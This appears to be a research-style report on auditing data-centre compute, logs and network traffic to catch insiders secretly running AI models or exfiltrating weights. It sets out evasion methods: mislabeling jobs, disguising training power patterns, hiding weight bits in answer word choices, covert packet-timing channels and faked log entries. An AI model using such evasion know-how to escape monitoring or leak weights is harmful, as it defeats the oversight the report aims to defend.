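Suppose a site has 100,000 accelerators in 12,500 servers of eight. It has 72 million accelerator-hours in a 30-day month. These figures are assumptions chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

| Term | Million accelerator-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Logged inference | 28.80 | 40% |
| Declared training | 25.20 | 35% |
| Declared research | 10.80 | 15% |
| Idle time and repairs | 6.48 | 9% |
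| Remainder | 0.72 | 1% |
| Capacity | 72.00 | 100% |

The first row comes from a log of 25.92 trillion tokens. If each server has eight accelerators and generates 2,000 tokens a second, each accelerator generates 900,000 tokens an hour, so the logged tokens would take 28.8 million accelerator-hours.

An insider who ran a 4-bit copy of the model on one server all month would use 5,760 accelerator-hours, or 0.008% of capacity. The server would generate about 5.2 billion tokens, enough for ten million answers of 500 tokens. If it draws 10 kilowatts and the site draws 150 megawatts, it would use about 0.007% of the site's power. Even an electricity meter accurate to 0.2% could be off by 300 kilowatts, as much as thirty such servers draw.

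A remainder of 1% could hide the use of 1,000 accelerators, or 125 servers. It could also come from an innocent mistake about speed. If the servers actually write 2,050 tokens a second, the logged tokens took only 28.1 million accelerator-hours, and the auditor has counted about 975 accelerators as producing logged tokens when they were doing something else.

Comparing one month with the next helps a little. If the same mistakes recur every month, they cancel out, so a rise in the remainder from 1% to 1.5% would be worth investigating even if nobody could explain the original 1%. But a server that was already running in secret when the comparisons began would cancel out too, because its use is part of the starting figure.

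Site totals can therefore reveal an undeclared training run on 10,000 accelerators, or thousands of hidden copies of a model running at once. An executive using a model that never refuses to plan a crime needs only one server for an afternoon, which is too little to show up in those totals.

### The same sum for each server

The hidden server is easy to miss because the auditor adds its use to that of 12,499 others over a whole month. A three-hour session on eight accelerators takes 24 accelerator-hours, and its share of capacity depends on which servers and what period the auditor includes in the total.

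| What the auditor adds up | Accelerator-hours available | The session's share |
|---|---|---|
| The site for a month | 72,000,000 | 0.00003% |
| The site for the same three hours | 300,000 | 0.008% |
| The server for a month | 5,760 | 0.4% |
| The server for a day | 192 | 12.5% |
| The server for the same three hours | 24 | 100% |

If the scheduler's records list the server as idle during those three hours but the server's counters show eight busy accelerators, the auditor can identify the discrepancy without converting any tokens.

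An insider would respond by giving the server a reason to be busy, such as booking it as a research job or reporting it as under repair while he used it. He could also send his requests directly to a server that was already answering customers. One extra request among 64 would barely change the power draw, but a trustworthy count of the tokens the server generated would let the auditor detect it. Checking each server makes it harder to hide use in the remainder, but the check depends on declared work being labeled truthfully.

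Checking often also produces many false alarms. The site has nine million server-hours a month, so a check that is wrong once in a thousand server-hours raises 9,000 false alarms a month, or 300 a day. Software could dismiss most of them by looking for a matching repair ticket or test. Anyone who can write repair tickets can get alarms dismissed, so the people who run the servers shouldn't write the tickets alone.

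Someone with root access can also alter the counters' readings before they reach the auditor. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, assumed that a company running its own hardware could neither switch off the counters they studied nor feed in false readings, but they say software alone can't ensure this. Baker and colleagues suggest electricity meters on the equipment that supplies each server, with seals and cameras to reveal tampering. Saleh K. (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, infers activity from how long a chip takes to do certain operations, without relying on trusted firmware or the manufacturer's counters. These delays are statistical signs that a chip is in use, not a list of jobs.

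### Compute accounting

Baker and colleagues give the fullest account of how to do this calculation, which they call compute accounting, when the party being checked wants to cheat. They write about governments checking one another's use of thousands of chips over several months, and offer three methods.

One method assumes that the developer did its declared work efficiently:

hours explained = declared operations ÷ (maximum operations per hour × efficiency)

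Suppose a chip can do 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour and a training job needed 1.8 × 10²⁴. At 50% efficiency, which Baker and colleagues say training runs commonly reach, the job takes 1 million chip-hours. At 40% it takes 1.25 million. If the auditor assumes 40% but the developer achieved 50%, the developer can hide 250,000 chip-hours of other use. The opposite error would leave an honest developer with 250,000 chip-hours it can't explain. Baker and colleagues would set the assumed efficiency near the best achievable and help developers reach it, perhaps with compensation.

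Another method estimates the number of operations from the power the chips draw, then caps the ratio of operations the developer may claim to operations the model requires. Training software often computes an intermediate result twice because this is faster than fetching a stored copy, so the chips do more operations than the model requires. Inference normally doesn't repeat work this way, so the method is easier to apply to a log of answers than to a training run.

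The remaining method compares each hour of chip activity with the power or network traffic pattern that the declared job should produce. A cheat might be able to compress the job into fewer hours while keeping the pattern, and Baker and colleagues say that researchers still need to test this. Cheats could also pad declared code with useless operations, so all these methods require someone to inspect the code.

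Meters can go on the whole site, on each server or on each chip. Metering the whole site takes only a few standard meters, but the auditor must then subtract the power used for cooling, networking and ordinary processors, and every subtraction adds error. Metering each chip avoids these subtractions, but may require a redesigned server with an extra component between the power supply and every accelerator. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden cables and unmetered backup generators. Temperature also affects training speed, which varied by 1–2% with the time of day when Meta trained Llama 3. That variation is as large as the whole remainder at the imaginary site.

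*Flop around and find out*, a forum post, describes an attempt to measure training work from outside using a chip's power draw, memory traffic and connections to other chips. The typical error was 10.4%. On training jobs the author designed to mislead the estimate, the error rose to about 25%, and the worst estimate was 41% too low. At the imaginary site, a 10.4% error in the training term would equal about 3,600 accelerators.

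### Why the same power can mean different amounts of work

Better meters wouldn't remove this uncertainty, because an operation has no fixed energy cost. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, analyse this with an energy balance:

E = r·D + s·X + E₀

E is the energy the meter measures. D is the number of declared operations, each using energy r, and X is the number of hidden operations, each using energy s. E₀ is the energy used by everything else, such as fans and idle circuits. The auditor knows E and D. The operator can change r by choosing different number formats, clock speeds or places to store the data.

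Suppose the developer declares 100 operations that could each use between 1.0 and 1.2 joules, and ignore the overhead. A reading of 120 joules could come from an honest developer whose operations used 1.2 joules each, or from one whose declared operations used 1.0 joule each and who used the other 20 joules for hidden work. If the hidden work ran in a number format that needs only 0.5 joules per operation, that would be enough for 40 operations.

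Kimpson and colleagues measured these ranges on Nvidia's A100 chips and calculated how much hidden work a power reading couldn't rule out. In the worst case, it was 1.16 times the machine's full capacity for declared work. The figure can exceed 1 because they assumed the declared work used a 16-bit format, and an A100 can do twice as many operations per second in an 8-bit format. The worst case combines the extremes of several ranges, which one machine may not be able to reach at once, but they found a schedule that hid at least 0.41 times that capacity. With the most restrictions on the operator, including reruns of the declared work under observed conditions, the amount that couldn't be ruled out fell to 0.059. If that held for the whole imaginary site, power readings couldn't rule out hidden work equal to that of 5,900 accelerators.

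These figures are for a company that arranges all its work to distort the meter's readings. One engineer can't choose the number format of everybody else's jobs, so she can hide much less computing. But she needs only eight accelerators, and ordinary variation in her colleagues' work would easily hide those.

### Chips that record their own work

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a more direct approach. A chip's firmware would pause the chip at random moments, copy the piece of the model in its memory to storage, and save a hash of the copy. The moments have to be random, or the owner could swap in harmless weights just beforehand. Inspectors would later pick chips at random, read the hashes, and demand the matching weights and their training records from the developer. They would also check the chips for physical damage, because an owner with unlimited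 access can defeat a chip's protections but would find it hard to do so without leaving marks.

Shavit aimed to catch large training runs that break a rule. For an owner with 100,000 chips, he estimates that about 60 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations within a month of its end. Catching a run the size of GPT-3's, about 400 times smaller, would take 24,300 inspections a year.

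His footnote on inference calls it a particularly straightforward extension, since the weights are in memory then too. A snapshot of a never-refusing model from a machine with no matching log entry would be strong evidence of an unlogged run, although it wouldn't show what anyone had asked. The difficulty is finding it. With Shavit's figure of one snapshot per chip every ten days, the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence of a server hidden for a month is

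q = (8 ÷ 100,000) × (1 − e⁻³) ≈ 0.000076

and a 90% chance of finding it requires

ln(0.1) ÷ ln(1 − q) ≈ 30,300 inspections a month

At 1,000 inspections per inspector a year, his rough estimate, that would take more than 360 inspectors for one site, while the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 for the whole world in 2021. A three-hour session is even harder to detect, because there is only about a 10% chance that any of its eight chips would take a snapshot during it. Inspecting every chip on the site would therefore usually find nothing. If the chips could report their hashes reliably over the network, inspections would matter less, and more frequent snapshots would help but would slow the chips.

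*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a continuous record instead of occasional snapshots. Each accelerator would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small "guarantee processor" that handles everything going in or out. For each job, this processor would sign a receipt stating which data the chip processed and how. Other processors could combine the receipts from, say, three chips into one statement of the total work behind a result. An inference receipt could show which model was running and whether its safeguards were on.

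A developer would prove that nothing else ran by showing that the receipts add up to the site's full capacity. Guarantee processors could also certify that a chip had been idle or switched off, which ordinary schedulers can't prove. In principle, this would reduce the remainder to almost nothing, and an unlogged session would appear as a receipt without a log entry.

Data centres already use accelerator counters, scheduler records and power meters to find faults and pay bills. Weight snapshots and workload receipts exist only as designs. Shavit describes his design as a set of open problems, including how firmware would find the weights in memory and how to detect forged training records. Petrie and colleagues call their mechanisms rough sketches and aren't confident that all of them are practical. Baker and colleagues expect cheats to be able to get around methods based on chips or sensors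 until research makes substantial progress.

Hidden inference is also a side issue in most of this work. Shavit says that people could copy an illegally trained model and run it undetected on consumer hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests slowing the connections into and out of groups of chips (128 per group, for example), so that the groups can't efficiently train a large model together but can still answer text requests. That restriction would stop a secret training run but not an insider's secret conversation with a model.

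### Telling training from inference

In 2024, Reuel and colleagues listed as an open problem how to reliably identify what a chip is doing, even when someone tries to disguise it. Several experiments in 2026 made progress on this problem.

Rahman and Tajdari read nine of the built-in counters once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. They collected 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip and tried 20 families of disguise, such as mixing training with inference or slowing the chip's clock. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo, 2026) measured the power of one Nvidia H200 chip ten million times a second. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) recorded the current going into a chip and trained a detector on permitted work, in this case inference and idling, without needing examples of forbidden work.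 *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a power meter for a whole facility.

| Experiment | Ordinary work | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari: chip counters | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% accuracy on the hardest cases |
| Gargiulo: fast power probe on one chip | 97% accuracy | Successful against many disguises, but not all, according to Kimpson and colleagues |
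| Kimpson: current into one chip | At least 99.9% of training periods flagged | At least 99.9%, across five disguises |
| Kimpson and colleagues: simulated facility meter | At least 96% of training runs detected, with 1% false alarms | The best disguise hid up to 73% of five-minute periods, but a full day's data still caught at least 87% of runs |

The facility meter is used to detect the rhythm of training, which alternates about once a second between heavy calculation and a pause while chips exchange results. An operator can hide this rhythm by varying the amount of work in each cycle, but in small tests this meant using 93–267% more computing to train an equally good model. Inference has no such rhythm, because the serving software keeps adding and removing requests. In the simulation, the run to be detected also took 90% of the AI workload's peak power. These are good results for finding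 secret training, but they suggest that the method is unlikely to find a single secret inference server.

Kimpson's detector treats inference as permitted, so it would not flag an unlogged conversation. Someone could retrain it to flag any activity, which would suit machines that are supposed to be idle. The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on one chip. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. One alarm is too few to estimate the rate well, but the rate would have to fall enormously for the detector to be practical at that scale. Kimpson also found that if the operator runs training during the initial recording, the detector can accept it as normal and never raise an alarm. The monthly site totals have the same weakness.

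These methods may be more useful for checking whether jobs are labelled correctly. If an insider booked a training job but used it as a private inference service, its power pattern might reveal this. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* gives some support for this idea. A detector fitted only to Llama training runs placed Qwen training runs close to those and inference further away. The insider could defeat the detector by training the model alongside his questions and discarding the updates. The extra step in training takes about twice as much computing as producing the outputs, so the disguise would triple his computing, but few people would notice that on one server.

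### Research jobs and reruns

The strongest objection to this accounting is that research uses computing unpredictably. Demand from customers follows a daily pattern, and engineers plan large training runs weeks ahead, but a researcher may use eight accelerators on Monday, 800 on Tuesday and none on Wednesday. Nobody can say in advance how much computing "declared research" should take, so an insider could declare almost any use to be research.

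Scher and Thiergart propose a check that doesn't require predicting the load. The developer keeps a register of what its chips did, a checker reruns part of the declared work on machines that both sides trust, and the developer then shows that too few hours are left over for a violation. Shavit would rerun short stretches between saved checkpoints and allow for small differences between machines. People have found ways to forge such records. But the checker has a real advantage, because the developer must commit to its records before it knows which stretches she will choose or what tests she will use.

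Rerunning a random sample of jobs is more likely to expose an insider the more false jobs he needs, just as Anthropic's monitor is more likely to read part of a session that contains more requests. If the auditor reruns 1% of jobs, someone who books a false job every day for a month has a 26% chance of having one picked, and at 5% the chance is 79%. Someone who needs only one afternoon faces a 5% chance even at the higher rate. If the sampled jobs are of average size, rerunning 5% of the imaginary site's research in full would take the equivalent of 750 accelerators, though rerunning short stretches would take fewer. It would make sense to sample a much larger share of the jobs that load a never-refusing model, since there are fewer of them and their misuse would be worse.

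Reruns also require researchers to save their code, data and random seeds. Most batch jobs could save these automatically. This is harder in interactive sessions, where a researcher types a command, looks at the result and decides what to try next. The system would have to record every command, which is close to keeping an access log.

An engineer can also hide unlogged use of the model inside a genuine job. Suppose she reserves 64 accelerators for ten hours, runs a real experiment on 56 of them, and talks to the model on the other eight. The experiment will rerun correctly, and the only sign of the hidden use is that the experiment could finish in about 8.75 hours on all 64 accelerators. One slow job isn't proof, because overheated chips and congested networks can slow training by tens of percent for hours, as Kimpson and colleagues note. But if one engineer's jobs regularly take longer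 than their reruns and her colleagues' jobs don't, the auditor has a good reason to ask her about it.

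## Checking logged outputs and network traffic

An auditor can also rerun single requests from the access log, which takes far less computing than rerunning a research job. She picks an entry, loads the named model on a machine she trusts, and checks whether that model would have given the recorded answer. The answer probably won't match if an insider questioned a model that never refuses but logged the released one, or if he deleted the real conversation and typed in a harmless one. However, an honest entry may not match exactly either.

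### Why identical requests give different answers

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Adding from left to right, it gets 100.4, which rounds to 100, and then 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8 and then 100.8, which rounds to 101. A large model does about a trillion additions per token, and their order depends on the chip, the software, and how many other requests the server is handling.

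The differences are tiny, but they occasionally change which of two nearly equally likely tokens is chosen, and the rest of the answer then differs. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a Qwen model answered one prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the most likely token, and gave 80 different answers. Fixing the random seed doesn't prevent this. Rinberg and colleagues sent OpenAI's GPT-4o mini the same prompt and seed 1,000 times. At about 95% of the points in the resulting texts, every run that reached that point continued with the same token, and at nearly all the others the runs split between two tokens. When they ran Llama 3.1 8B locally, 99.8% of points had a single continuation, so most of the noise probably comes from busy, varied servers.

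The auditor therefore gives the model the recorded question and answer together, rather than asking it to write the answer again. In one pass, the model scores the possible next tokens at every position, given the recorded text up to that point, so one early difference can't carry over to later positions. This is also three to five times faster than generating the answer.

### Telling rounding from substitution

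Karvonen and colleagues built a test called Token-DiFR around the way much serving software picks a token. The software gives each possible token i a total score and picks the highest:

total(i) = ℓ(i) + T · g(i)

Here ℓ(i) is the model's raw score for the token, g(i) is a random number that the seed determines, and T is the temperature, a setting for how random the text should be. An auditor who knows the seed can reproduce every g(i) exactly, so only rounding in ℓ(i) can differ. She then measures how far the recorded token fell short of the winner in her own run:

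δ = highest total − total of the recorded token

Suppose T is 1 and three tokens have these scores.

| Token | Raw score | Random number | Total | δ if the log has this token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 5.00 | 0.30 | 5.30 | 0 |
| grey | 4.20 | 1.09 | 5.29 | 0.01 |
| seven | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.20 | 4.10 |

Rounding on another machine could easily have put "grey" ahead, but not "seven". The auditor caps extreme values of δ, averages δ over many tokens, and compares the average with those from honest runs on hardware she accepts.

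In the experiments, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. Within 300 tokens, the test could separate a 4-bit copy of a model from the original almost perfectly. In a random pair of one honest batch and one 4-bit batch, the 4-bit batch would have the worse score more than 999 times in 1,000. One ordinary answer could therefore expose an insider who logs a 4-bit copy under the original's hash. Mixed hardware makes the test less sensitive. When the honest runs came from two types of Nvidia chip, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 became hard to detect on Qwen3-30B. Larger changes were still easy to detect, so the test should still catch someone running a different model.

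Karvonen and colleagues also describe several alternatives.

| Method | What it uses | Reported performance | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation-DiFR | Compressed activations that the server saves with the text | Detects a 4-bit copy from 2 tokens; 25–75% less data than earlier methods of this kind | Doesn't check how the server chose the tokens |
| TOPLOC | The 128 largest activations in the last layer | Needs extra data for every answer | Misses small changes such as quantization |
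| Rank-based uniformity test | Answers only, without the seed | Typically 100 comparison answers per prompt | Tests whether answers are typical of the model, not whether a given one is genuine |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A mathematical proof of the computation | About 18 days of proving for 2,000 tokens on a 13-billion-weight model | Far too slow |

Methods that compare activations have a serious weakness when used to check a log. An insider could write a harmless conversation himself, run the model over it, and save activations that match perfectly. Token-DiFR would catch this, because the words he typed would not be the ones the model would sample using the seed.

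### Hiding weights in ordinary answers

Rinberg and colleagues use the same idea against a thief who controls the servers that run a model and hides its weights in ordinary answers. He might encode a bit by choosing one of two equally natural words, and an accomplice posing as a customer would decode it. A separate, trusted server checks the answers by rerunning a random sample of the logged requests. Rinberg and colleagues assume that the thief can't predict the sample, choose the seeds used to generate answers, or send data by another route. If he could try many seeds, he could pick genuine model outputs that happened to carry his message.

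Their statistic is the fixed-seed sampling likelihood, the probability that the model, given this seed and ordinary rounding noise, would have produced the recorded token. They estimate it by assuming that the noise in the raw scores follows a bell curve, and flag tokens below a threshold. Likelihood alone is imperfect, since about 0.1% of honest tokens from Qwen3-30B got the worst possible score, so they also check the token's rank among the raw scores. A low-likelihood token counts as dangerous if it ranks outside a set number of top tokens, such as the top eight, and as suspicious otherwise.

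If the test would accept any of k tokens at some position, a thief can hide at most log₂ k bits there, so eight acceptable tokens allow up to 3 bits and a single one allows none. Without the test, he could use the whole vocabulary, which for Qwen3-30B means about 17 bits per token.

The experiment used 500 prompts from real conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens from four open models with 3 to 30 billion weights, two from the Llama family and two from Qwen. On Qwen3-30B, a thief could send out less than 0.5% of the data he could have sent without the test, which slows the theft by a factor of at least 200. If the weights take up a terabyte and the service sends out about a terabyte a day, stealing them would take more than 200 days instead of one.

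The paper's abstract gives a false-positive rate of 10⁻², or 1%, for this result, but its list of contributions gives 10⁻² percent, or 0.01%. Over the roughly 250,000 honest tokens in the experiment, the higher rate would produce about 2,500 false alarms and the lower rate about 25. A later paper that relies on the result uses the lower rate.

A less cautious calculation suggests the thief can hide even less data. In the experiments, only about 2% of positions had more than one acceptable token. If each of these positions has two choices, he can hide about 0.02 bits per token. This estimate assumes that his accomplice doesn't know the seed and that he can try only a limited number of answers before sending one. Even then, he might find prompts with more of these positions than usual.

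The experiments also used the simplest way of generating text. Many commercial services have a small model draft several tokens for the large one to accept or reject, and the auditor would have to reproduce this drafting too. Some versions accept any draft that is likely enough, which would give a thief more tokens to choose from.

As with research jobs, random reruns are much better at catching someone who cheats often, as a weight thief must, than someone who cheats once. If 1% of messages carry hidden data, about 460 random checks have a 99% chance of including at least one of them. If an insider falsifies one entry among ten million, 460 checks have about a 0.005% chance of including it. For staff use of unreleased models and models that never refuse requests, the auditor could probably rerun every entry, since each rerun takes less compute than the original.

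### What recomputation takes for granted

The method explicitly assumes that the log correctly records every message between users and the servers. Rinberg and colleagues explain that a thief could defeat it by sending answers that never reach the log. He could also log the answer the model would have given without tampering and send something else. An insider can use the same trick by running a harmless question through the released model and logging that exchange in place of his own. The entry will pass every rerun because the harmless run took place.

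Baker and colleagues point out that an operator could also hide computing by claiming to have run the same request more often than it did. Each copied log entry would pass a rerun and account for computing that was used for something else. They suggest checking for near-duplicates and expecting the operator to reuse saved results for repeated requests.

To protect the records, Rinberg and colleagues propose two ledgers, one for inferences and one for models. Each would be a Merkle tree, which hashes the entries, then repeatedly hashes groups of those hashes until a single hash covers everything. Someone can then prove that an entry is in the ledger by showing only a few hashes. Whenever a server loaded a model, a question or an answer into memory, it would hash that item and check that the item was in the right ledger. Other systems would keep the hashes they had encountered and later check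 that these were still in the ledgers, so anyone trying to alter past entries would have to break into many systems at once.

This protects integrity well, but it is weaker at stopping unlisted models. The thief controls the server that makes the check, so the check would have to run in an enclave or somewhere else he can't edit it.

### Recording what crosses the boundary

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that would hash everything entering or leaving a data centre, creating a record without trusting the server. They have treaties between rival states in mind, so they designed it for a company and an auditor who don't trust each other's hardware.

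Traffic from outside normally arrives encrypted, and a gateway at the site decrypts it. The device sits between that gateway and the internal network that leads to the accelerators. A large site would need many of these devices, and the accelerators must have no other connection to the outside.

The device first removes places where a sender could hide a message. Packet headers have fields that the sender can fill in almost freely. A sender who chooses between port 5000 and port 5001 for each of 1,000 connections a second can send about 10 MB a day that way. The device overwrites such fields with random numbers that neither party controls. Each party commits to a number before either reveals one, and the device combines the two. It also holds packets back and releases them on a fixed schedule, so their timing carries less information.

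It then hashes the packets' contents, without the headers, in groups of an agreed size. Only the hashes go to the auditor. A passive splitter on the fibre carrying them gives the company a copy of the signal, so it can confirm that nothing else is leaving. When the auditor later picks a hash, the company must produce the exact data behind it, and a secure cluster reruns the requests. The company can claim that a disk failed, but it can't invent other data with the same hash. If 0.1% of the company's records were false, 3,200 random picks would have a 96% chance of including at least one false record.

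If each hash covered only one token, the auditor could read the traffic by hashing all 200,000 tokens in a typical vocabulary and looking for matches. But checking a hash that covered a month of traffic would mean rerunning a month of work.

For a site with 100,000 accelerators that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the company would have to store 1,260 petabytes of plain data a year and the auditor 200 petabytes of hashes. The company's hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the site's cost. The estimate is deliberately high because it assumes that each token is sent separately with about 200 bytes of packaging. Sending tokens in batches could cut the total by orders of magnitude. Nobody has yet tested the complete design, but the researchers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a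 few months.

They also list ways of sending hidden data that would remain.

| Hidden channel | Estimated capacity | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Number of packets in each 10-millisecond window | Up to 19 bits per window | Fix the number for each connection |
| Order of packets from different connections | Potentially very high | Have the device impose an order |
| Choice of words in the model's answers | About 40 megabits a second from 200,000 accelerators | Make the model's calculations exactly repeatable |
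| Faked hardware failures that cut answers short | About 1 kilobit a day | Look for unusual failure rates, or add random fake failures |

At 40 megabits a second, a terabyte of weights would leave in under three days. The earlier example assumed the same 0.5% leak but took more than 200 days because the site sent out less text. Here the site sends text at full capacity, and the thief controls every answer. A test that leaves a fixed share of the capacity open therefore protects a large service much less than a small one, just as a proportional cap on bandwidth does.

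Exact repeatability would close this channel, because the auditor could reject any answer that differed by even one token. It already seems achievable on fixed hardware and software. According to Cankaya and colleagues, the Chinese developer DeepSeek published code in 2026 that makes a frontier model's outputs exactly repeatable, supposedly with little loss of speed. It would be harder for a developer that uses three makes of chip, because the auditor would need a matching machine or an accurate simulation for each one.

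All these defences work best against someone moving terabytes. A secret answer of 500 tokens is about two kilobytes, or 16,000 bits. At the leftover rate of roughly 0.1 bits per token, an insider who controlled a server could hide it in 320 ordinary answers, which a busy service sends in seconds. Even by faking failures, the insider could get it out in about two weeks. Cankaya and colleagues accept that low-bandwidth leaks are probably impossible to prevent and that other checks must deal with secret computing inside the site. Few insiders would go to such trouble, though, and the boundary record works much better against the rest.

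### One question, asked from two places

Suppose an engineer has loaded a model that never refuses requests onto a research server that isn't connected to the access log. She questions it one evening from home and the next day from a terminal inside the site.

| Record | Asked from home | Asked inside the site |
|---|---|---|
| Access log | No entry | No entry |
| Boundary record | Hashes of the question and the answer | Nothing |
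| Reruns of logged requests | Nothing to rerun | Nothing to rerun |
| What an auditor can find | Traffic with no matching entry | No discrepancy |

In the first case, she can't remove the evidence by deleting files from the server, because the auditor already has the hashes. If the auditor picks one of them, the company has to explain data that has no log entry. Neither check could expose her on its own, because reruns start from existing log entries and hashes are of little use without a log to compare them with.

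The auditor still has to pick the right hash, and 3,200 random picks from a day's ten million messages have about a 0.03% chance of including hers. Comparing every message would be much better. If the device hashed each answer separately and the log stored the same hash, software could match the two lists without anyone reading the text, and the hash of her answer would have no match in the log.

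Remote work makes network traffic harder to check. Someone working remotely would probably connect through an encrypted session, so the device would hash encrypted data, and the company would have to keep the session's keys to show later what the data contained. Such sessions also carry code, error messages and charts, which don't belong in a log of model use. The company would therefore need to record remote sessions too, and a person or program would have to search them for a model's answers.

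In the second case nothing crosses the boundary, so both checks give the same results as if she had never used the model. She can read the answer and walk out with it in her head. Much ordinary AI research also sends nothing across the boundary. Agents write code for other machines at the site, and one model's answers go straight into another model's training data, without passing through the device. An auditor could still use totals of computing used to notice that chips were busy on a server that was supposed to be idle.

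A developer can shrink this gap by keeping desks and ordinary terminals outside the boundary. Anyone who wants to read an answer then has to move it across the boundary. Technicians who repair the machines would still need some access inside, but there are fewer of them, and a second person could accompany them.

### Taps inside the site

Network taps, devices that copy the data passing along a cable, could also go on the site's internal connections. Baker and colleagues consider placing them between individual chips or between servers. Taps between chips would capture the most data, including the intermediate numbers that chips exchange as they run a model. But those links carry terabytes a second, use proprietary technology, and often sit in the same package as the chip, so adding taps would mean redesigning some of the most advanced hardware. Taps between servers would be easier to add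 because the links are more standard and carry around 100 gigabytes a second.

A tap on one server's link at full speed would fill a one-terabyte drive every ten seconds. At a site with 12,500 servers, one such tap per server would collect 1.25 petabytes a second in total. In about 17 minutes, that would exceed the boundary record's 1,260 petabytes for a year. The taps would therefore have to keep random samples or process the data as it passed. A sample would probably include part of a training run that lasts weeks, but it could easily miss a two-kilobyte answer.

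According to Baker and colleagues, no one has yet solved the problem of determining from logged outputs and network traffic whether a cluster ran only what its operator declared. Checking the traffic also conflicts with the enclaves that protect weights from administrators, because traffic between chips is encrypted. They suggest either giving the keys to closely supervised analysis machines or turning off confidential mode in normal operation. The second option would give an engineer with root access a chance to copy the weights, which seems a bad trade for a developer worried about insiders.

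Taps between servers would also miss most of what happens in the engineer's session. A 4-bit copy of a trillion-weight model fits on one server with eight accelerators, so the chips exchange their intermediate results inside that server. Only the question and the answer travel over the network cable.

That traffic is small enough to record in full, so a cheaper tap might work. Large sites usually have one network that brings requests and files to a server and a separate, much faster one that links accelerators. Cankaya and colleagues note that their device could go at any level of the slower network, including close to the servers. A tap there would record a question sent from the next room as well as one sent from the engineer's home, but not one typed at the server itself. It would also record a script that she copied over with forty questions already in it, though the script might not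 stand out among the day's research code.

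## Doing safety research through logged interfaces

Research computing is hard to check from outside, so a developer could instead record research as it happens. Safety researchers would then have to give up direct access to the weights, or use it only where the system records what they do. Many would object, since their job is largely to look inside models. The argument that they could manage has three premises:

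1. Researchers can write most experiments as requests to a service that holds the weights.
2. The service can be fast enough for them to use it willingly.
3. A reviewer can tell from the log entries what the researchers did.

If requests are too limited or too slow, the developer will keep handing out the weights. If nobody can interpret the entries, the log will be complete but of little use.

### What researchers need from a model

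Testing what a model can do usually requires only sending it text and reading its replies. Interpretability research also needs the activations, and often the gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a given number inside the model changed slightly. Researchers edit activations to find out what they do. They also train probes, which are small classifiers that use activations to predict, for example, whether the model is lying. Sparse autoencoders are larger networks that researchers train to split activations into many components, only a few of them active at a time, in the hope that each has a recognizable meaning.

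Two tools give researchers much more than text. NNsight, from a group led by Northeastern University, lets them run experiments on a remote copy of a model. *vLLM-Lens* describes an add-on for the widely used serving program vLLM, and the add-on's code is in a UK government repository. The table compares both tools with the services that developers typically sell.

| Need | Text interface | Hosted fine-tuning | NNsight | vLLM-Lens |
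|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | No | No | Yes, at any layer | Yes, but only the main stream of numbers between layers |
| Gradients | No | No, the service keeps them | Yes | No |
| Edits to internal states | No | No | Yes | Yes, by adding vectors to the main stream |
| Training probes | No | No | Yes, on the server | Supplies the activations |
| Training sparse autoencoders | No | No | Possible for small ones | Supplies the activations |
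| Fine-tuning | No | Yes, by a fixed method | Yes, for adapters | No |
| New inference code | No | No | No | No |

Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, give the best reason to accept the first premise. They observe that research on a trained model's internals follows one pattern, in which the researcher inserts code between the model's steps. That code can be separated from the code that runs the model, so somebody else can hold the weights. The argument seems right for most interpretability work. It is less convincing for research on training methods, which studies the code that changes the weights, and it fails for work on making the serving code faster.

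### How an NNsight request works

Suppose a researcher wants to know what three neurons do in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model. Her laptop first downloads an outline of the model, which gives the size of each layer but contains no weights. She writes a few lines of code that give the model the prompt "The truth is the", set the three neurons to 10, and save the output.

Nothing runs yet. NNsight records each operation as a node in what Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call an intervention graph. An intervention has three parts:

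I = {C′, G, S}

C′ is the set of operations she has added, G the links that read values out of the model, and S the links that write values back in. The graph can't contain a loop, so a value she writes into the model can't affect any value she used to calculate it. NNsight can also check the sizes of all the arrays on the laptop before sending anything, which catches many mistakes.

It then converts the graph to JSON, a common text format, and sends it to a server run by the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a public service. NDIF queues the request and passes it to machines that already have the model loaded. If the model is split across many chips, each part gets the whole graph. The model runs as usual until it reaches a layer included in the graph. The server then carries out the researcher's operations, puts any changed values back, and continues the run. In this example, the model's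 next word changes from "truth" to "lie". Only the values she marked for saving return to her laptop.

A request can also contain a whole training loop. One published example trains an adapter for Llama 3.1 70B on 100 copies of a blank prompt paired with the answer "Paris". The server creates the adapter, updates it and returns its trained weights. The adapter is of little use to anyone who doesn't have the model.

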